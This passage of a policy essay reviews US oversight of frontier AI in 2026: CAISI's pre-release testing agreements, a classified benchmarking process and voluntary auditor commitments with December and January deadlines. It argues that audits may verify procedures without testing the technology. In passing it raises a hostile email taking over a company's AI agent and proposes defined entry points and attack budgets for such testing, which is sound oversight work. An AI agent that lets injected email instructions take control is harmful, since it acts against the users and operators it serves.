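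The US government has since gained more access to models before release. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Early access makes realistic testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to Defense One (2026), an executive order in June directed agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the process is classified, outsiders can't check how realistic the tests are.

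The newest American audit commitments by companies are not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

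The auditors will therefore start before the companies have to settle the standards. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking evidence about a company's procedures for evidence about its technology, and the auditors could make that mistake. An auditor could confirm that a company had a safety team, complete records and regular board meetings without learning whether a hostile email could take over its agent. If the January standards specified the entry points to test and the attack budget for each, the auditor could check the results and repeat some of the attacks.
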